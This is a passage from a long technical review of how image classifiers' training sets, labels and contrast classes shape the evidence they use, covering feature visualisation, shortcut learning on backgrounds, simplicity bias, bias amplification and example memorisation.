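Dai judged the pictures by eye and reports no count of how many heads or bodies they contain. Even a careful count would depend on the pictures being reliable, and Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone who controls a network can make its optimised pictures show anything. To Inception-V1, a CNN trained on ImageNet, they added a small circuit with a detector that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images that activation maximisation produces on its way from noise to a finished picture. With this circuit, a "feather" unit still responds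 to feathers in photographs but responds to doughnuts when given a synthetic image, so activation maximisation draws a doughnut. When every class unit had such a circuit, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Nobody tampered with Dai's networks, so a test that Geirhos and colleagues ran on the ordinary Inception-V1 is more relevant. If an optimised picture of a cat shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as a photograph of a cat. They measured this similarity layer by layer, on a scale where two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes, such as a cat and a pizza, score 0. The optimised pictures scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third.

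They also proved a limit on what any such picture can guarantee. Suppose we know which images raise and lower a unit's activation most, and the activation for each. For most kinds of function that the unit might compute, another function of the same kind has the same extremes but behaves very differently elsewhere. So no rule for predicting the unit's response to a new image is guaranteed to do better than always guessing the midpoint of those two activations. The theorem covers the worst case, so optimised pictures may still be informative about typical networks.

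Dai's pictures maximise a class score in the last layer, and pictures of this kind failed the layer-by-layer test. But comparing pictures from two networks is safer than relying on either picture alone. A distortion that the method always introduces should appear in both sets, and to produce Dai's result it would have to favour heads in one network and whole dogs in the other. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using such pictures to explore, not to confirm. Dai used them for both purposes, forming the guess about contrast classes from the heads and checking it with the whole dogs.

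Maximising a logit can also hide some of the evidence. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) asked entrants to find trojans, which are triggers planted in a network to make it give a chosen label whenever they appear. Two entrants, Tagade and Rumbelow, stopped maximising logits because doing so tended to hide subtle features, such as trojans, behind stronger natural ones. The cat–dog network may therefore still use bodies as weak evidence, even though they are missing from its pictures. Dai also tried replacing the CIFAR-10 training set with a small number of optimised pictures from a ten-class network, and the result was poor. The pictures may lack much of the evidence, or there may simply have been too few of them.

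Newer methods make clearer pictures. *VITAL* (2025) matches the statistics of generated pictures to those of real ones. In a study with 58 people, its pictures were easier to interpret than those of earlier methods. But people could find a picture easy to understand even if the network processes it very differently from a photograph, so such a study can't answer Geirhos and colleagues' objection.

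### Whether the contrast class caused the difference

Dai also used different starting images for the two networks. A picture of a cat already contains a furry body with legs, so the gradient steps might alter the face and leave the body unchanged. The procedure could therefore produce only dog heads from the cat but whole dogs from an aeroplane, which has no dog-like parts, even if both networks relied on the same evidence. Only the noise image gave the networks a comparable start, and Dai does not discuss its results separately.

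Chance is another possible cause. Dai retrained networks from new random weights only to check a different result, about how they label noise, and reports no such repetition for the dog pictures. Using images reduced to 5% of their pixels, Carter and colleagues found that two ResNet-18s trained on identical data can differ a good deal in the pixels they need, so one network per pair is weak evidence.

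Heads may also stand out for reasons unrelated to cats. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues (2016) studied an AlexNet trained to detect objects in PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. They blacked out one labelled body part at a time and measured how far the class score fell. The torso mattered a lot for horses and cows but less for cats and dogs, and the head was very important for cats. They suggest two reasons. People often photograph pets close up, with the body out of view, while pictures of horses usually show the whole animal. Dogs' torsos also vary a lot with breed and size, while horses' torsos are much alike.

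If CIFAR-10's dogs also have these properties, the properties would favour heads in any network that learns from those dogs. They can't explain why the aeroplane–dog network produced whole dogs, because both networks saw the same dogs. The contrast class therefore remains the most plausible cause of the difference, although the starting images or chance could also explain it.

Two contrast classes, one dataset and one design are too little evidence to show whether the result generalises. But the pattern matches what the training loss favours, which gives some reason to expect it elsewhere.

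### A stronger design

A better experiment would measure the evidence on ordinary dog photographs instead of inferring it from synthetic ones. Researchers would train perhaps twenty networks for each pair of classes, starting from different random weights, and test them all on the same dog photographs with either the head or the body masked. For each network, they would record how far the log odds of "dog" fall with each mask.

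The two kinds of network may produce logits on different scales, so raw falls in the logits are hard to compare. Dividing the fall for the body by the fall for the head cancels the scale. If Dai is right, this ratio should be larger for the aeroplane–dog networks, and the gap between the two groups should exceed the spread within each group, as dependence requires.

More contrast classes would test Dai's explanation as well as the basic result. Like dogs, horses and deer have four legs and a torso, so networks that tell dogs from either animal should rely on the head, as the cat–dog networks do. Networks that tell dogs from ships should use similar evidence to the aeroplane–dog networks. A different pattern would suggest that something other than shared anatomy is responsible, such as how hard the two classes are to separate.

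The masks need controls too. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between a part's average size and its effect on the score. A dog's body could seem important only because masking it removes more of the picture, so the experiment should include masks of the same size placed elsewhere. They also point out that blacking out a part along its edge leaves its outline visible. A rectangular mask would hide the outline better, and trying several kinds of filling would show whether the patch itself affects the score.

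If a study still uses optimised pictures, the optimisation should start from the same images for every network, and the judges should not know which network each picture came from.

### Networks trained on scenes and on objects

Larger experiments have compared networks with entirely different lists of classes. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) studied two networks with the same architecture. One had learned to recognise ImageNet's objects, and the other had learned to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, from the 2.4 million images in a database called Places.

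Both networks were shown 200,000 pictures, about half from object collections and half from scene collections, to find the 100 that activated each layer most. At an early layer, 55% of the object network's top pictures and 47% of the scene network's came from ImageNet, an object collection. Near the output, the figures were 78% and 24%, so the networks differed more in their later layers than in their early ones.

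Zhou and colleagues then asked online workers to name what each unit responded to. In the last convolutional layer of the object network, 15 of the 256 units detected dogs and several more detected parts of dogs, which fits the large number of animals in ImageNet. In the scene network, 15 units detected buildings, 9 detected people and 6 detected lamps, although no label in its training set named an object.

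To explain why those objects emerged and not others, the researchers used 8,220 scene photographs in which people had labelled every object. The number of units that detect an object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object appears in the photographs, and 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which it is the most informative clue. This favours proportionality to how well a feature separates the classes, as the log-likelihood ratio would suggest, over proportionality to how common the feature is. The evidence is indirect because the number of units that detect an object does not measure how strongly the object affects the output, and the photographs were not the training set.

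One of their experiments does show that the network relies on particular objects. They removed objects from a photograph one at a time, each time choosing the object whose removal lowered the correct class's score least, and stopped when the network no longer recognised the scene. This left roughly the minimum the network needed. For bedrooms, the bed remained in 87% of cases, a wall in 28% and a window in 21%. Almost every bedroom photograph surely contains a wall, but so do photographs of other rooms, so a wall does little to distinguish a bedroom from them.

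*Network Dissection* (2017) replaced the workers with an automatic test that checks each unit against concepts people have marked in a separate set of pictures. It found more distinct concepts in networks trained on scenes than in those trained on ImageNet. Retraining the scene network three times from new random weights gave similar numbers of concepts, though not necessarily the same ones, so the difference is probably not due to chance. The paper also reports that a network trained to colour in black-and-white pictures had almost no units for colour, and suggests that units represent what the task requires. A simpler explanation is that this network never received colour as input, so it couldn't learn to detect it.

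Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues measured how well combinations of filters could find object parts, such as wheels and legs. In the last convolutional layer, the average precision was 23.2% for a network trained on ImageNet and 18.1% for one trained on scenes. They conclude that a network learns parts to the degree that its task needs them. But a network trained for object detection on PASCAL VOC alone scored 18.2%, which they attribute to the dataset's small size. A low score can therefore have causes other than the choice of classes.

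According to *Places* (2016), features from scene-trained networks work better for recognising scenes, and features from object-trained networks work better for recognising objects.

All these comparisons change the photographs along with the labels. A network trained without close-ups of dogs is unlikely to learn a detector for dogs' noses, whatever its classes are. A comparison can isolate the effect of the classes only if the photographs stay the same.

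### The same pictures with different labels

In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) kept ImageNet's images but replaced the 1,000 labels with between 2 and 64 broad ones. They ran the images through an existing network, found the direction in which its representations varied most, and split the images in half along that direction to get two classes. They then split them again along the direction with the next most variation to get four classes, then eight, and so on. For each set of labels, they trained three networks from scratch with different random starting weights and kept all other settings the same.

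The networks trained on coarse labels learned different representations from the 1,000-class network, not just less detailed ones. With four classes, the new network's representations fell into four distinct regions, although the same four groups overlapped in the network that had supplied the labels. Mehta and Bonner also tested whether discarding detail would give the same result. They reduced the representations of fine-grained and coarse-grained networks to their leading dimensions and compared both with recordings of brain activity. With only a few dimensions left, the two differed in how well they matched the brain, whereas they should have matched it about equally well if coarse training only discarded detail.

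Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched human brain activity in high-level visual areas as well as or better than the 1,000-class network did. They also agreed more closely with human judgements of which objects look alike, and the best of them did better than much larger models. When Mehta and Bonner instead grouped the same images by raw pixel values, which mostly capture brightness and contrast, the resulting networks matched high-level brain areas less well than an untrained network did. This is the clearest evidence here that labels matter, because the images and the range of class numbers were the same.

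With eight classes, broad labels made by a powerful network can pass on at most three bits per image of what it had learned. The researchers also saw similar trends with labels based on a dictionary-like hierarchy of words and with handmade labels, so the trends don't seem to depend on that network. A more serious limit is that they compared representations, which shows what the networks encode and how they arrange it, but did not test which features the networks rely on.

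A classifier can retain information that it doesn't need to predict its labels. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into five pairs: aeroplanes with dogs, cars with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with lorries. They trained a ResNet-18 on these labels until it made no errors on the training images. At that stage, a network's last-layer representations of all images with the same label are expected to converge towards a single point, an effect called *neural collapse*.

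The representations formed five tight clusters, each containing two smaller ones that corresponded to the original classes. Yang and colleagues used an automatic method to split every cluster in two and trained a simple classifier on the result. The classifier identified the ten original classes with over 93% accuracy, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes through the training set. The structure of the images appeared early in training, before the grouping imposed by the labels.

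This counts less against the idea that classes shape evidence than it may seem to. The loss did not require the network to tell aeroplanes from dogs, but it did require it to tell both from cats and ships. Aeroplanes and dogs have little in common, so the network presumably needed separate features for each. A dog's body, for example, would help distinguish it from a ship however aeroplanes were labelled. Merging dogs with cats would be a harder test, because the network could then classify both using only the features they share.

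A theoretical paper, *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024), models each class as a group of subclasses with some features in common and some of their own. In this model, coarse labels make the units that detect a common feature grow faster than those that detect a subclass's own feature. The difference is a factor in line with the number of subclasses, because a common feature appears in all of them and so has that many more chances to lower the loss. The network learns only the common features well and fails on images that lack them, whereas fine labels make it learn both kinds.

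An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) found that on most of its datasets, networks trained on fine labels were better at assigning coarse labels than networks trained on the coarse labels themselves. Fine labels should not have helped if they only added distinctions that the coarse task doesn't need.

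### Features that networks share

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* that networks trained on different sets have a good deal in common, which suggests that the training set does not shape everything they learn. They showed 22,248 pictures of objects to each of 162 vision models with different architectures, training methods and training sets. For each model, they used the similarities between its representations of the pictures to extract 50 dimensions, each of which groups pictures that share a property, such as being animals or being red. They then scored every dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other models, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

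The agreement scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Even repeated runs of the analysis on a single model typically agreed only to 0.84, so the top score is better than it looks. Dimensions that many models shared were mostly about kinds of object. People who looked at the pictures with the highest values on each dimension found a common concept in 80% of the most widely shared dimensions, but could find no pattern in 78% of the least shared. Untrained networks scored close to zero, so the agreement comes from training and not from the architecture alone. Yet differences in training data did not explain which models had more of the shared dimensions, and neither did architecture, training objective, size or accuracy.

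This counts against the strong claim that each training set produces its own features from scratch, but a weaker dependence is still possible. The training sets overlapped. ImageNet-1k, for instance, is part of ImageNet-21k, and both were used. Models may therefore agree because their training sets contain many of the same kinds of object. Most models also had their own dimensions, which contributed as much to a model's similarities as the shared ones.

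Shared dimensions are also compatible with Dai's result, because they concern what networks encode, not which features the networks use to tell two particular classes apart.

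## How features that accompany a class become evidence

A training set determines the list of classes and also what else appears in the pictures of each class. Pictures of cows mostly show them on grass, and pictures of camels mostly show them on sand, so a network can lower its loss on these pictures by learning to recognise grass. This is called *shortcut learning*. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) treats "shortcut" and "spurious" as largely the same thing, with "shortcut" stressing how easily a network comes to rely on the feature.

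### A cow on a camel's background

Suppose a collection has equal numbers of cow and camel pictures, each with two cues that are independent within each class. The animal's shape indicates the right class in only 90% of the pictures, because some animals are distant or half hidden, while the background does so in 95%. The shape then adds ln 9 = 2.20 to the log-odds of the class it indicates, and the background adds ln 19 = 2.94.

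The cues agree in 86% of the pictures, and the ideal classifier then gives odds of 171 to 1 for the class they indicate. When they conflict, the background outweighs the shape by ln(19/9) = 0.75 in log-odds. A cow-shaped animal on sand therefore gets a 32% chance of being a cow, and the classifier answers "camel". That is the best answer for this collection, where 68% of such pictures show camels. Because it follows the background in every conflict, the shape affects only its confidence. The classifier is right 95% of the time, five points better than it could do from shape alone.

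In a zoo where the ground under an animal has nothing to do with its species, the same classifier would still go by the background, and its accuracy would fall to 50%. On a farm that keeps camels on grass and cows on sand, it would be wrong about every animal. The weight of 2.94, which was correct for the collection, is wrong for the zoo. Correcting it is harder than correcting for class proportions, because the correction differs from picture to picture and applying it requires knowing each picture's background.

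Changing the training set is simpler. If half the cows and half the camels stand on sand, the background contributes ln 1 = 0 to the evidence, and a network trained on those pictures can use only the shape. It is right 90% of the time on any mix of backgrounds, including the original collection, where it scores five percentage points lower than the classifier that used the sand.

### Birds on the wrong background

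*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset called Waterbirds, made by pasting birds cut from photographs onto pictures of oceans, lakes or forests. The task was to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird had the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images showed a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind appeared equally often on both backgrounds.

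A ResNet-50 pretrained on other images and then trained on Waterbirds reached 97.3% accuracy when the four combinations of bird and background were weighted by their share of the training set. Its accuracy was only 60.0% on the worst combination, a gap that an ordinary test set would mostly hide.

The network had labelled every training image correctly, including the exceptions. It had probably memorised many of the exceptions individually, since what it learned from them carried over so poorly to new pictures. Consistent with this, when Sagawa and colleagues penalised large weights heavily, the network could no longer fit all the exceptions, and its accuracy on the worst group fell to 21.3%. When they stopped training early instead, accuracy on that group fell to 6.7%. Average accuracy stayed above 93% in both cases.

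The birds themselves provided enough evidence for much higher accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks to minimise the loss on whichever group was doing worst at that point in training, instead of the average loss. With the same two restraints, accuracy on the worst group rose to 84.6% and 86.0%. This method requires a background label for every training picture.

Part of the gap may come from class imbalance rather than backgrounds. If 56 waterbirds on land are 5% of all waterbirds, the training set has about 1,100 waterbirds and more than three times as many landbirds. This imbalance adds about 1.2 to the log odds of "landbird" for every picture, on top of what the forest contributes. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports a similar effect, measured on Waterbirds, where the landbird majority had become a second shortcut.

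### Separating objects from their backgrounds

Pasted birds are artificial, and a network that separates only two classes has little need for features other than the background. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues grouped ordinary ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle. They then made versions with the object removed and others with the object pasted onto the background of another picture.

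Networks trained only on backgrounds classified normal pictures with roughly 40% to 50% accuracy, where chance is 11%. Some of this accuracy came from the size of the removed rectangle, which showed how large the object had been. A network trained only on cut-out objects scored 23% on the background pictures, apparently by using that size.

Xiao and colleagues tested how much ordinary networks depend on backgrounds by pasting each object onto a random background from its own class, and then onto one from a random class. Both versions have the same rough edges from pasting, so the difference in accuracy is due to the background. A ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes scored 89.9% on the first version and 75.6% on the second. Across network designs, the gap was 13 to 22 percentage points for networks trained on the nine classes and 6 to 14 points for those trained on the whole of ImageNet.

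Two other figures from the study are easy to over-interpret. For 87.5% of the objects, some background made the network answer with the background's class, but this figure comes from trying many backgrounds and counting the worst result for each object. The study also concludes that a network needs the background to classify about 35% of the pictures, because it got them right when they were intact and wrong when the background was replaced at random. But the new background usually came from another class, so it may have misled the network even if the network hadn't needed the original. Testing the objects on a plain background would distinguish the two cases. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), which reports that recognition declines steadily with semantic distance, includes such controls, placing cut-out objects on black, white and random noise.

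Xiao and colleagues also did the equivalent of balancing the cows and camels. They trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, so that the background no longer predicted the label. It scored 17.3 points higher than a network trained on the original pictures when test backgrounds were random, and 22.3 points higher when they always came from a wrong class. It did worse on the original pictures, as expected from the cow example. The objects and labels came from the same source in both training sets, so this is good evidence that a classifier's reliance on backgrounds depends on its training set.

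Other changes to the training set had little effect. Splitting the nine classes into 144 narrower ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, to 13.3, although having to tell one breed from another should make a network rely more on the animal. Adding more pictures made no noticeable difference, as one would expect if the new pictures have the same backgrounds as the old. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why networks trained on all of ImageNet relied less on backgrounds. They also found that more accurate networks made better use of backgrounds and were misled by them less.

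### Colours, players and medical devices

Researchers chose and controlled the feature in those experiments, but in ordinary data someone first has to notice it. Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for such features with a method that finds the smallest set of pixels whose removal changes a network's answer, or the smallest set that preserves it. The method treats the three colour channels separately, so it can show whether colour matters. Such searches can easily produce adversarial examples, so the method lets an altered picture activate a unit only if the original picture did too.

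The pixels that preserved VGG-16's prediction of "school bus" were mostly yellow, while those for "minivan" followed the edges of the vehicle and often lost its colour. Wagner and colleagues checked this by swapping the colour channels, which changes yellow to another colour but keeps shapes the same. After the swap, the network still recognised 8.3% of the 42 school buses it had recognised before, compared with 83.3% of 21 minivans. In 80 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, at least three quarters of the pictures lost their correct label after the swap.

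Several of the most affected classes are dog breeds, including the redbone, the Irish terrier and the Rottweiler. ImageNet has so many breeds that coat colour presumably helps to tell them apart, as the idea of a contrast class suggests. The test is weak for grey, black and white animals, because these colours have nearly equal values in all three channels and exchanging the channels hardly changes them. Zebras kept their label every time and Weimaraners, which are grey dogs, kept theirs 96.6% of the time, but a network could get these results even if it relied heavily on a Weimaraner's grey coat.

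It is also debatable whether yellow is spurious for a school bus, since in some countries nearly all school buses are yellow. The sports pictures are a clearer case. The method could stop GoogleNet, another CNN, from answering "hockey puck" or "ping-pong ball" only by also deleting parts of the players and their sticks or bats. Wagner and colleagues attribute this to how often pucks and players appear together in ImageNet. They show example pictures but do not count the training images that contain players, so the link to the training set, though plausible, is unmeasured.

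Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a dataset of faces in which only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. The network was 94.8% accurate on average but 41.1% accurate on the worst combination of hair colour and sex. *Attention IoU* (2025) compares the image regions that a network uses for different attributes, and reports that blond hair, compared with wavy hair, has a spurious link with "male" that does not appear in CelebA's labels. Since blond men are rare in the labels too, this presumably means a link beyond what the label counts explain, which could come from something that nobody labelled.

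The same thing happens with medical images. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) includes heat maps showing that a standard classifier trained on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, focuses on medical devices. Patients with tubes or wires in their chests are often already being treated, so a device can predict the diagnosis well in a hospital's records, but it would not help diagnose a patient who hasn't been treated yet. The heat maps are again examples, and they cover a bias that researchers already knew about. *SpurBreast* (2025) provides a controlled version, with sets of breast MRI scans in which either the strength of the scanner's magnet or the vertical alignment of the image goes with the label, and a set in which neither does.

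### Whether reliance grows in proportion to the correlation

These results concern whether a classifier depends on a feature that accompanies a class, but not whether that dependence is proportionate. To judge proportionality, one can use the cow example to work out how much the background should count at each level of correlation. In the table below, the shape still agrees with the label in 90% of the pictures, while the percentage in which the background agrees varies.

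| Background agrees with the label | Weight of the background | Chance that a cow shape on sand is a cow | Ideal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 86% | cow |
| 80% | 1.39 | 69% | cow |
| 90% | 2.20 | 50% | either |
| 95% | 2.94 | 32% | camel |
| 99% | 4.60 | 8% | camel |

The background's weight rises steadily, but the answer changes suddenly once the background is more reliable than the shape. An experiment that records only accuracy on conflicting pictures could therefore show a sudden jump even when the network's evidence is exactly proportional. A gradual fall in accuracy also does not show that the evidence is proportional.

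Hermann and colleagues selected Waterbirds images so that the bird identified the label in 99% of the training pictures, while the share for the background differed from one training set to the next. As that share grew, ResNet-18s became more accurate on pictures where bird and background agreed and much less accurate where they conflicted. An ideal classifier with access to both features changed far less. If the cues were independent, it would classify by the bird (log-odds of 4.60) over any conflicting background less than 99% reliable. The same thing happened on CelebA, where the label was "attractive" and the accompanying feature was smiling. Reliance on an accompanying feature therefore grows with its correlation with the label, and by more than the correlation justifies.

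#### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues explain the excess by distinguishing a feature's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training set, from its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. The ideal classifier weights features only by predictivity, because making a feature larger or brighter adds no information about the label.

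They first tested this on artificial data, where each example has a core feature and a shortcut feature. Each feature z is a random number whose average is +μ for one class and −μ for the other. Its sign gives the right label with a probability ρ that rises with μ. To make a feature more available, they multiplied it by a larger amplitude a before mixing the two features into a 100-number input. They measured how closely a network's answers followed the shortcut rather than the core feature, and subtracted the same measure for the ideal classifier.

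When both features were 90% predictive, networks relied too much on the one with the larger amplitude. When the shortcut's amplitude was large enough, they preferred it even though it was less predictive than the core feature. Deeper networks had a larger bias, and networks without a non-linear step, such as setting negative values to zero, had little. In a version with images, the two features were the colours of a circle and a square. A ResNet-18 favoured the colour of the bigger shape, even when it was somewhat less predictive.

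The researchers also derived the effect mathematically for a simple network with one hidden layer, using the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that describes how very wide networks learn. A linear network shows no preference for the more available feature. In a non-linear network, the feature with the larger product aμ has more influence, where a is the feature's amplitude and μ depends on its predictivity. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28, and 80% to μ = 0.84. In this theory, a background with 80% predictivity therefore has more influence than an object with 90% predictivity if the background's amplitude is more than about 1.5 times the object's.

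The formula is a useful guide to the direction of the effect but not to its size. Its derivation assumes that the data vary little within each class and replaces part of the network's mathematics with a simpler curve. The difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure. The experiments are stronger evidence, especially those on Waterbirds. Enlarging the birds, removing patches of background and removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on conflicting pictures.

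One objection is that the comparison unfairly favors the ideal classifier, which is given the features, whereas a real network has to learn what a waterbird looks like from a few thousand pictures. Some of the measured excess may reflect how hard birds are to learn from so few examples, and more pictures might reduce it. Predictivity and availability may also be less separate than the theory suggests. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* measured a shortcut's availability at different levels of correlation with the label, and found that availability rose with the correlation. When there are several shortcuts, however, the paper's measure can miss one that the network learns later than another.

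Size and colour are only two of the things that affect availability. Many ImageNet networks rely more on texture than on shape, which may be another effect of availability, and this reliance depends partly on how the networks were trained.

### When one simple feature is enough

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found a more extreme departure from proportionality. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of ordinary training to produce simple rules. They measured simplicity by counting the straight pieces a boundary needs to separate two classes using one feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if positive examples have high values and negative ones have low values, and six if the classes alternate in seven bands along the scale.

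Researchers trained networks on data in which one feature was simple, the rest were complex, and every feature predicted the label perfectly on its own. To see which features a network used, they shuffled the values of some features among the test examples and measured how its scores changed. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the scores to chance level, while shuffling all the complex features did not change the network's answers and barely changed its logits, even when there were 249 complex features.

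An image version of the experiment stacked a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class always paired a zero with a car, and the other always paired a one with a lorry. Four well-known CNN designs relied entirely on the digit. They could have used the vehicles, since GoogLeNet distinguishes those cars from lorries with 95.4% accuracy when there is no digit.

Once a network trained on such data uses the digit to classify every picture correctly, learning about the vehicle would reduce the loss very little. But Shah and colleagues got the same result when the simple feature was less reliable than the complex ones. They made it right for only 95% of the examples and left each complex feature perfect. Small networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy. Networks trained with it reached about 95% on new examples and relied on it alone. Their accuracy on the training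 examples was 98% to nearly 100%, so they had fitted many of the exceptions in a way that didn't generalize to new examples, much as the Waterbirds network seems to have done.

This is the clearest case against proportionality, because the features with the strongest evidence in the training set had no measurable effect on the answers. It is uncertain how far this applies to photographs. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that it applies more widely, and they add that their search over training settings does not rule out better ones. Morwani, Batra and colleagues point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that this work used partly synthetic datasets because nobody had a general and rigorous definition of a feature. They supply one, but only for networks with a single hidden layer.

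The background experiments also suggest that the effect is less extreme in photographs. The Waterbirds network correctly classified about 60% of the worst group, and a ResNet-50 still recognised three quarters of the objects that Xiao and colleagues moved to random backgrounds. Those networks combined several kinds of evidence. The background in a natural picture rarely indicates the class as reliably as a digit does, so a network has more to gain from learning about the object.

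### Bias amplification

A classifier's predictions can also exaggerate an association in its training data. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey, defines *bias amplification* as the difference between the bias in a trained model and the bias in its training data. It credits the term to Zhao and colleagues, who studied how models recognise situations in pictures. If 70% of the people cooking in a training set are women and the model labels 80% of the cooks as women, it has amplified the bias. A later definition by Wang and Russakovsky accounts for groups of different sizes.

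Some amplification happens even when nothing has gone wrong in training. In the cow example, 95% of the animals on grass are cows, but the ideal classifier calls all of them cows. Its probabilities average 95% over those pictures, which matches the data. The exaggeration comes from replacing each probability with a single answer. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) proves a similar result for class proportions. When the features barely separate two classes, even the best possible classifier may almost always give the slightly more common label. Checking whether a network's evidence is out of proportion to the data therefore requires looking at its probabilities or logits, because counting its answers can't show this.

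Real networks also amplify bias. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) designed a simple image task in which they could set how strongly classes were associated with groups. Amplification correlated with the network's accuracy, capacity and overconfidence and with the amount of training data, and it varied greatly during training. It appeared mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class. This matches what Hermann and colleagues found about available features, though the task was again synthetic.

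Balancing the data does not necessarily remove the problem. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that a network can perform worse on one group than another because that group's pictures are harder for it to learn, even when the groups are equally common and there is no obvious shortcut. Real collections also tend to contain several accompanying features. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) proposes a measure of bias amplification for such collections. The measure corrects for groups that are over- or under-represented and can be used when the test pictures come from a different source than the training pictures.

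## What a few training examples can do

The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds relied heavily on backgrounds, but it also correctly labelled the few training pictures of waterbirds on land, probably by memorising many of them individually. If single pictures can change a network, the evidence it learns may depend on exactly which pictures are in the training set, as well as on which features are common in them.

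### A score for memorisation

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave example-level memorisation a formal measure. For image i in a training set S, with pixels xᵢ and label yᵢ, the score is

mem(i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, training on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, training on S without image i]

where h(xᵢ) is the trained network's answer. The probabilities are taken over the chance elements of training, such as the random starting weights. Suppose that 95% of networks trained on a set with an odd photograph of a boat label that photograph correctly, but only 20% do so when it is left out. Its score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised when the score exceeds some fixed value, such as 0.5.

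The average score over a training set equals the expected gap between training accuracy and test accuracy. A network that classifies every training image and 76% of test images correctly therefore has an average score of about 0.24.

Measuring the score directly means retraining many times without each image, which takes millions of runs for a set of 50,000 images. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated it with far fewer runs. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and gave each network a random 70% of the images. Each image was present for about 70% of the networks and absent for the rest, so they could score every image in a dataset using the same networks. The estimates are probably a little high, because a training set that lacks 30% of the images also lacks some of the pictures most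 similar to the one being scored.

About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more, and 18,099 of the 50,000 in CIFAR-100 scored above 0.25. The highest-scoring images were a mix of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled ones. Removing the 32% from ImageNet lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The memorised images therefore contributed more to test accuracy than typical ones, even though some were mislabelled.

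### Rare subtypes

Feldman explains this by treating each class as a mixture of subtypes, a few common and many rare. Images of birds, for example, vary by species, viewpoint and setting. In a training set of n images, many subtypes will appear only once. Memorising that single example helps to classify later images of the same subtype if the subtype makes up about one in n of all images, but not if the example is an outlier that will never recur. A single example isn't enough to tell which case applies, so a learning algorithm has to memorise both kinds to benefit from the useful ones.

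Feldman gives a numerical example with 50,000 subtypes and 50,000 training images, where the k-th most common subtype has a frequency proportional to 1/k. About 17% of the images are then the only example of their subtype. With ten classes, the lowest achievable error rate is about 15%, and a learner that fails to fit these images has an error rate about 7 points higher.

The argument assumes that nothing else in the training set reveals the label of a lone example. This assumption fails for a mislabelled picture that resembles many correctly labelled ones, and Feldman accepts that memorising such a picture can do harm. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that memorising errors may make a model worse when many labels are wrong.

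Feldman and Zhang tested the theory by looking for test images that depend on a single training image. They defined a training image's *influence* on a test image as the change in the probability of classifying the test image correctly when the training image is included. They searched for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15. On ImageNet they found 1,641 such pairs, which included 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set. Of those test images, 1,298 depended on just one training image.

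On CIFAR-100, they found 1,015 pairs of a training image and a test image. They retrained the network without the paired training images, which were at most 2% of the training set, and test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Almost all of the loss came from the paired test images, where accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%.

Some of this comes from how people collected the pictures. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were nearly always near-duplicates, which are common in CIFAR-100, or photographs from the same session. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs looked alike without coming from the same session. The theory therefore has good support for a few per cent of test images. For most of the 18,099 memorised images in CIFAR-100, the search found no test image that clearly benefited, although it would have missed small benefits spread over many images.

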